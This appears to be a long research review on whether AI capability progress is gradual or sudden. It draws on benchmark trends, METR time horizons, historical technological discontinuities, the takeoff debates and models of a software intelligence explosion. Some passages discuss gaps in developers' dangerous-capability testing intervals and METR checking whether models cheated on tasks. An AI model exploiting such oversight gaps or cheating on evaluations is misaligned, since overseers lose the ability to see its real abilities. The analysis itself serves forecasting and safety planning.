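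A new kind of model can cause such a bend without any sudden advance. If reasoning models start out level with the older kind but improve more than twice as fast, the best score begins to rise at their faster rate. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, because Epoch AI estimates that the turning point came five months before the first reasoning model came out.

The slope also depends on how researchers build the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions set the size of a point, so a different, equally reasonable scale could turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. Stretching the scale smoothly can't remove a sharp break at a particular date, but with a dozen or so record-holding models, a sharp break is hard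 to distinguish from a gentle curve.

Including unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier figure, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone with only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single step up, at Claude Mythos, with no change in its rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single step.

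Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers can't check it. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

### METR's time horizons

To find a model's 50% time horizon, METR times skilled people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

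*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In the new estimates, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

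Some of the change in measured time horizons comes from the analysis rather than the models. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

Model releases in 2025 give some evidence against jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring the time horizon to eight hours by August of that year. Developers made that increase, and several trained models with much more compute than GPT-4. Yet GPT-5's horizon was only about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than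 usual, without any very large jumps. Even an eight-hour horizon would have put GPT-5 only about eight months ahead of schedule, at the 135-day doubling time he estimated for 2025.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7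 Sonnet's was about an hour. This may explain part of the rapid growth in that period, though the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards.

METR's task set also couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR gave this warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A later model with a 200-hour horizon might have looked similar to one with a 20-hour horizon, so the chart might not have shown a very large jump. METR also measures only some releases. After the May update, it still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

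An update in November added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

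Performance on everyday work has risen more slowly than METR's chart might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore no more than a few hours, months after METR measured 16 hours or more on its own tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real jobs, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures don't come from a fixed test, and its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

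### Fast climbs on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly than either of these measures. The most striking case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published these scores in 2026:

| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
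| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own context tools | 99.9% |

The best ARC-AGI-3 score under the standard setup rose from almost zero to nearly two-thirds in about five months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra as a noticeable step change in what frontier models can do. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't solving them by trying every possible action.

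The climb looks steady when measured in odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds rose 86-fold between March and July, or about threefold a month. Between July and September they rose 3.9-fold in six weeks, which is slightly under threefold a month. When odds rise steadily from a low level, the score stays near zero at first, then rises quickly through the middle range and flattens. Three scores are too few to establish this pattern, but the fast stretch could have happened without a sudden change in the models.

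There is also no earlier rate to compare it with, because researchers tend to design new tests just beyond the reach of existing models. Scores therefore start near zero, and nobody knows how long the ability had been building before the test existed. Astra was close to the trend on the ECI. Epoch AI scored it at 167 in September 2026 and GPT-5 at 150 thirteen months earlier, a rise of about 16 points a year.

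Scores depended on the setup as much as on the model. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. The other setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. With that setup, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of the same kind of context tools on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they tripled its 7.8%, it would have reached about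 23%, so most of the distance to 99.9% would still come from the newer model.

However, a better scaffold may have been enough for some older models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for its own product with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in July. If the claim holds up, much of the apparent jump between July and September was already possible with the July model.

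Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose similarly. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra fourteen months later. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores come from slightly different tests.

Rivals have usually caught up quickly. By late November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that the leading models all scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's general index when Fable was set below its most expensive level. If one company had made a jump worth years of progress, its rivals probably wouldn't have matched it within weeks.

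### Crashing waves and rising tides

A steadily growing horizon could still mean sudden change for the people who do a particular job. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then on slightly longer ones. In a rising tide, they improve on short and long tasks together. Which pattern occurs depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

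The MIT researchers started with a US government list of job tasks. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%, which were 62.6% of the list. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them.

People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use it without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers 60,845 evaluations of answers to 12,078 examples drawn from 6,648 tasks.

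Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Success fell only slowly with length. The fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

where T is the time a person would need, in minutes, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula gives a 68% chance of success on a ten-minute task, 62% on a 100-minute task and 55% on a task of almost 17 hours. At the average success rate, making a task ten times longer lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points.

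Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate of frontier models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models outperformed smaller ones by more on short tasks than on long ones. The slope of success against task length varied by occupation and was indistinguishable from zero in about half of the job families.

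Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data and got a much steeper slope of −1.08. With a steeper slope, the same growth in horizon means a larger rise in the odds of success on a given task. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a task, and its successor's horizon is 32 times as long (five doublings). The log-odds of success on that task rise by the size of the slope multiplied by log₁₀(32), or about 1.5 times the size of the slope. The table also includes an invented curve that is steeper still.

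| Curve | Slope per tenfold length | Success after five doublings, starting from 50% | Doublings needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | −0.27 | 60% | 54 |
| METR's data, refitted | −1.08 | 84% | 13.5 |
| Invented steep curve | −2 | 95% | 7.3 |

Mertens and colleagues distrust doubling times as a measure of speed because, if success rates barely fell as tasks got longer, a tiny improvement would produce an enormous increase in the horizon. In their data, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

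Even on the steep curves, change takes years. If the horizon doubles every four months, success rates take about four and a half years to rise from 10% to 90% on METR's refitted curve and nearly two and a half on the invented curve. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) itself describes METR's "rapid surges" as taking a few years. On the MIT curve, at its own doubling time, the same rise takes about twelve years.

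Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but to explain the difference they would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5. The most likely explanation is that METR's tasks mostly have one right result that a program can check, while many of the MIT tasks have many acceptable answers. OpenAI's research tasks seem to be closer to METR's. Success in October was 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, which implies a slope of about −1.5, though from only two points.

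The study's design may also favour finding a rising tide. The GPT-4 screening removed tasks where a language model seemed of little use, which are the ones where a model could go from useless to capable. Each example had to fit in about 150 words, contain all the necessary information and need only a written answer of up to 700 words. This format removes much of the difficulty of a project that takes a person a week, because the model never has to find information, use software or recover from its own mistakes.

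The curve is also an average over thousands of tasks, and the study tested each one with only one or two examples. Like average error during training, the curve could change smoothly even if models mastered each task suddenly, at a time unrelated to its length. So the results are good evidence that models didn't suddenly master whole groups of tasks of similar length, but weaker evidence about individual tasks or about agents released since August 2025.

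### How often developers test

Developers can test models more often than they release them. Several have published safety frameworks that set a maximum interval between tests for dangerous abilities. The length of that interval implies an assumption about how much a model can improve between tests.

Early frameworks mostly set the interval between tests as growth in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for testing at every twofold increase. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024. The table converts these increases into time at 10.7-fold growth a year, the rate in the 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, and then into ECI points at 15 a year. The last column assumes that the developer tests the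 finished model from the hypothetical 145-day run, and shows when the test before that one would take place.

| Developer | Growth between tests | Time | ECI points | Previous test during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3.5 months | 4 | day 73 |
| Anthropic | 4× | 7 months | 9 | day 36 |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | 9 months | 11 | day 24 |

Testing at these intervals works if dangerous abilities grow at roughly the average rate and the developer sets its alarm level at least one interval's growth below the dangerous level. But it leaves months of a long training run unobserved, so an ability that appeared within a few thousand steps could go unnoticed until the run ends.

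Compute is a poor guide to gains from post-training. R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics took about eight days of reinforcement learning and less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. None of the three compute rules would have required a new test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore also required one after three months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic's October 2024 version extended this to six months of such progress and kept the fourfold rule.

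A fixed number of months covers more progress when progress speeds up. At 15 ECI points a year, models gain 7.5 points in six months. If the pace doubles, as METR estimates it roughly has at Anthropic, they gain 15 points in six months.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework dropped the twofold rule and made certain events the trigger for testing, such as a planned release or an internal agent that substantially advances what its systems can do. This avoids unnecessary tests, but for models used only inside the company, someone has to notice a large gain before the framework requires testing.

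Testing also takes time. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, because runs fail and people must check whether the model cheated. A developer could achieve a gain like R1-Zero's before getting the results of a test begun on the first day of training.

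## Arguments from the history of technology and human evolution

The record of AI releases covers only a few years, so steady gains so far can't rule out a jump later. Researchers have looked for guidance in two longer histories: how often other technologies advanced abruptly, and how humans became so much more powerful than other apes.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. The researchers fitted a line or curve to each trend's past progress, then compared each new advance with the fit's prediction.

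Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it amounted to at least 100 years of progress. It called one robust if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke it.

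| | All | Robust only |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities of more than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Discontinuities of more than 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one of more than 10 years | 20 | 16 |
| Trends with at least one of more than 100 years | 15 | 12 |

Just ten events produced the 14 large, robust discontinuities, because one event can break several trends.

Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At a fourfold gain every thousand years, that advance would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000.

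The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sped up messages by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The fastest ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London, while the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours.

AI Impacts found no comparable jump in the two AI trends it studied. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped popularise deep learning, was not even a ten-year discontinuity, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Ratings of the best chess programs showed no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018.

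### What the counts can show

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share that had a large, robust one, nearly a third, is closer to an upper limit for technology in general than to a typical rate. But it followed some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed jumps. Old records are also patchy. Two advances in cotton processing, in 1747 and 1788, look like discontinuities of over a thousand years each, perhaps only because so little is known about earlier machines.

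Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the metric. The 1858 cable was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. When AI Impacts multiplied the rate of data transmission by distance, it found no jump between 1840 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

How large a technological jump appears also depends on the curve used to project the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that better matched the growth of warships. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can explain away real jumps by choosing the metric and the time window.

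Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. If METR's 50% time horizon doubles every four months, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) takes 11 doublings, or less than four years. A model that made that leap overnight would be an enormous shock, but it wouldn't reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

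Some large, sudden jumps in technology happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. Planes then became faster, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner.

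Intercontinental missiles are a clearer case. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first successful one had to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Steady progress can therefore produce a sudden result, which people can predict if they track the right quantity.

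### Why AI Impacts doubts a jump at AGI

The history of other technologies is a poor guide if AI differs from them in some important way. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts examines several reasons to expect a jump in progress when developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AI Impacts finds none convincing but considers the question open.

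One argument for rapid gains is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever discovers it would make huge progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things, yet large, sudden jumps in progress are rare. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is simple even compared with those discoveries.

Another argument is that a developer could run a vast number of copies of an AGI as soon as it had trained one. But developers can copy any software, and the new copies usually replace copies of something slightly worse. Copying can increase the effect of a jump in capability, but it can't easily cause one.

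AI skills are also uneven, so by the time a system can do every part of a job well enough to fully replace a person, it may be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts expects this whenever one kind of process replaces another. People can use a system for the parts it does well before it can do the whole job, which spreads its effect over time.

A new technology might start at a high level on some important measure that nobody had improved before. AI Impacts doubts this, because people have usually already tried to improve anything important by other means. For instance, an AGI that could transform the economy would raise the profit a company can make from its resources, which companies have been trying to do for centuries.

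These replies rely heavily on the claim that jumps are rare. AI Impacts based that claim on about five verified advances worth more than ten years of progress, but its investigation eventually found 20 robust ones, so its description of the base rate as extremely low looks too strong. Large, robust jumps were still uncommon in the later data, averaging 1.4% of the new data points in a trend.

### From apes to humans

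The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, a short time in evolutionary terms. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Yet only humans have built cities and travelled to the moon. If a modest change to a brain can have such large effects, perhaps a modest change to an AI system can too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the example of nuclear fission, where a small, smooth change in one quantity can produce a completely different outcome. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, a thousand neutrons die out within a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, they grow to about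 21 million over the same number of generations.

The same material notes that models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five fourfold increases, each at least as large as the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. None produced a leap in power comparable to the one from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that nobody knows where the threshold is or whether size is what matters. A sudden jump therefore remains possible, but the argument can't predict when it will happen.

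Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted at length in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), argues that human evolution provides little evidence about AI. Natural selection favoured apes that survived and had offspring, not apes that designed tools, did science or accumulated knowledge. Small changes that greatly improved those abilities could therefore go untried for a long time. Knowledge also mostly helps the group, whereas selection acts largely on individuals. AI developers, by contrast, keep trying to make their systems more useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

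A commenter on *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* attributes the human leap to culture. Animals learn a lot, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated over generations, which explains the leap without assuming that a small improvement in the brain had an extreme effect. Training already preserves what a model learns, so AI developers may not be able to make a similar gain.

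Ngo accepts part of Christiano's reply but thinks culture might have a threshold. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 learners on average, compared with 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture might therefore help a species little until its other mental abilities allow accurate copying, and then quickly become useful. A commenter objects that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each skill might cross its threshold at a different time and the total number of skills could still grow smoothly.

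Ngo also gives only a 30% chance that developers will always find simple, powerful improvements promptly. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their models, and may train them on whatever is easy to measure, as evolution in effect did with apes.

If researchers overlook an idea that becomes more valuable as compute grows, progress stays slow until they find it, then jumps further than it would with other ideas. The transformer seems to be such an idea, since its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. But if extra compute can substitute for missing ideas, steady growth in compute makes progress smoother.

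In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answers that the goal of selection matters, not how clever the selector is. Someone who studies physics for years and then picks up abstract algebra quickly hasn't suddenly become better at learning; they just weren't trying to learn algebra before. Even developers who search as blindly as evolution would tend to make gradual progress if they kept whichever systems were most useful.

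Ngo imagines someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leans slightly towards thinking they wouldn't, and both admit that the case is hard to reason about. Human evolution shows that modest changes can produce a large gain, but it is weak evidence that AI development will follow the same path.

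### Before and after advanced AI

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, distinguishes sudden emergence from an explosive aftermath. Sudden emergence means AI jumps from a much lower level of ability to a very high one. An explosive aftermath means the world changes extremely fast once such AI exists. Gradual progress could lead to an explosive aftermath, and a sudden breakthrough could have slow effects, for example if companies took years to adopt it.

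Christiano expects very fast change, but he doesn't expect transformative AI to emerge suddenly. He argues that because developers compete, someone has probably already tried any affordable improvement that would make AI much more profitable. Developers should therefore have slightly worse AIs that are already changing the economy a great deal before they build one that can transform it.

He calls this a "slow takeoff", a misleading name because it is slow only compared with a jump. According to AI Impacts, his test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than today. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, uses "slow takeoff" only for changes that take decades or centuries.

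Yudkowsky expects much less economic warning. In a written debate with Christiano, he imagines an economy growing at about 5% a year and then a sudden catastrophe. He and Soares think a missing ability, such as better long-term memory, could hold AI back. Once developers supply it, several other abilities could suddenly become useful together. AI that improves AI could be another threshold. They consider a fast takeoff fairly likely, but their argument that superintelligence would be deadly doesn't depend on it.

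Byrnes makes the boldest prediction of sudden emergence. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that superintelligence will come from a learning algorithm closer to the brain's, not from present language models. This algorithm might seem unimportant while researchers are still working out its main parts. But he guesses that once it starts doing impressive things, reaching superintelligence will take no more than about 30 person-years of further research, or three years for ten people.

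Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers with much the same brains as their distant ancestors, which suggests to him that one general learning method can do all of these things. AI Impacts' reply about simple discoveries and Christiano's point about competition also apply here. Neither is decisive if most companies are working on language models and few are looking for the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

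| | Why progress would be gradual or sudden | What people would probably see first |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Companies quickly make profitable improvements. | Weaker AI greatly speeds up economic growth. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Small improvements can cross a threshold. | Fairly smooth progress, with little warning of where the threshold is. |
| Byrnes | A new algorithm supplies most of what intelligence needs. | An obscure line of research with modest results. |

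Model scores have risen steadily in recent years, as Christiano would expect, but this doesn't refute the other two views. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that measurements can rise smoothly before a threshold, and Byrnes is making predictions about a different kind of AI. A better test would be whether AI transforms the economy before it reaches human ability in most fields.

### The bet on a mathematics medal

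Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet that could resolve before the events they disagreed about. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky lists events he thought were more likely in Christiano's version of the future, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, though he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet much before the end of the world. He didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after AI had become dangerous.

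They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a two-day contest of six problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win a gold medal under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified only Google's result because OpenAI hadn't entered. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. According to a reader's comment on Christiano's post, the prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation.

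Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance, and Christiano had given it 8%. By Bayes' rule, someone who trusted their views equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky's twice as much weight as Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's views would have gained only about 10% in relative weight, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano thought a smaller update toward Yudkowsky's views would also be reasonable, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

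The result is clearer evidence about timing. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought a traditional theorem-proving program was most likely to win, but the winning systems were language models.

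The models' result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is weaker evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were unusually easy for the contest. The hardest problem the models solved was rated 25 on a difficulty scale by the US team's coach. By May 2025, a Google model had solved a US contest problem rated 30, and an earlier Google system, AlphaProof, had solved a 2024 IMO problem rated 40. The new models did show that they could write five complete proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission for each.

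So Yudkowsky won the bet, but the path to the medal looked more like the gradual progress Christiano describes. Christiano had also warned that the bet would be weak evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested so little in theorem proving. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests. In 2025 that was problem 6, rated 50, and neither company's model found the right answer.

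## Models of AI research done by AI

AI systems already write much of the code that developers use to build new models, and they may one day do all of the research. Better AI would then find better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms would produce better AI. If each round took less time than the last, progress would speed up even without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

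An obvious objection is that however fast the research goes, developers still have to train the resulting model. Leading training runs take about three months, so a company that trained its models one after another could produce at most four generations a year, even if AI systems finished all the research between runs in an afternoon.

### Spending some progress on shorter runs

Tom Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. For AI that has taken over all AI research, he roughly estimates five doublings, though he thinks it could be as few as two or more than ten.

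Each time software efficiency doubles, a developer can train either a better model or an equally good one in half the time. Suppose the first five doublings go into better models, which double the speed of research. The developer then uses a sixth doubling to halve training time. Research and training both take half as long, so the whole cycle is twice as fast after six doublings instead of five.

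A formula shows how much this matters. Let A be software efficiency, starting at 1, and let g₀ be its initial growth rate. If the pace doubles every N doublings, then

growth rate = g₀ × A^(1/N)

and A becomes infinite after a time

T = N/g₀

Real progress would reach some limit first, but T is a convenient measure of how long the explosion lasts. Raising N from five to six makes the explosion 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where N would otherwise be one, retraining raises it to two and doubles the time. Retraining therefore slows the fastest scenarios the most.

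Davidson treats research and training as alternating steps. In practice, a company can keep improving its algorithms while a model trains, which would reduce the delay.

### Why his spreadsheet gives a longer delay

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model that begins on the day AI takes over all the research. The first AI able to do all of it has just finished a 100-day training run that used 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the compute of the hypothetical run in earlier sections. In the model, software efficiency doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025.

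In one version, better algorithms improve the AI immediately, as a better prompt or tool might. In the other, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. The table gives the time until software efficiency becomes infinite.

| N | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
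| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

If N is 3 and the first run takes 100 days, the explosion takes 16 months instead of five. This is about three times as long, whereas the simpler argument implies only 20% longer.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how long training runs last when AI takes over research. The 20% figure is based on developers shortening their runs gradually as research speeds up, so runs are already short by then. In the spreadsheet, research suddenly becomes ten times faster while runs still last 100 days. New training adds to a large existing total, so it makes little difference at first. The model's total effective training grows by only 60% after 60 days, but 13-fold after 200 days. Retraining therefore causes a longer delay when AI takes over research more suddenly.

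The spreadsheet probably understates the delay for some discoveries, because it represents training as one continuous run, and a fundamentally new design might require starting over. But it leaves out gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently, which could arrive without a new pretraining run.

### Can runs keep getting shorter?

Davidson assumes that developers can divide training among enough chips, and he warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. The assumption looks reasonable at first for pretraining. In the hypothetical 145-day run, a developer could halve the length of each step about eleven times before reaching Epoch AI's estimated minimum. Chips would become inefficient well before then, but several halvings seem possible. Algorithms that need less data would also reduce the number of steps.

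Reinforcement learning on long tasks is harder to shorten, because halving the computation an algorithm needs doesn't make an eight-hour experiment finish in four. Suppose 10 days of a 100-day run are unavoidable waiting. Halving the other 90 days five times would cut the run to 12.8 days, compared with 3.1 if there were no waiting, and no amount of software progress could bring it below 10. Doubling efficiency would therefore no longer halve the run, though progress could continue because each generation could still improve on the last by more than before.

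A company also doesn't have to finish one model before starting the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. These dates are only a month or two apart, but they don't show how long each run took, and the runs may have overlapped or started from a shared base model. Still, a company that works this way can put what it learns into a new model more often than every three months.

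### Learning what no person has written about

Training also needs data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson doesn't think an explosion would require ever more data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse data across experiments. But he expects two other data problems to slow progress.

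AI that matches human researchers on today's methods could fall behind them on methods it invents itself. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer thanks to millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, and would have learned much less from the original paper alone. If AI invents a replacement, there would be no human-written literature on it at first. AI could write a paper about it, but current models learn poorly from a handful of documents. A company could address this by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

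Better data would also become harder to get. Companies now improve their data largely by using human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, it has to make better examples itself. Davidson thinks it can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because a model can write better solutions if it thinks for longer. But this takes more compute than copying an expert does.

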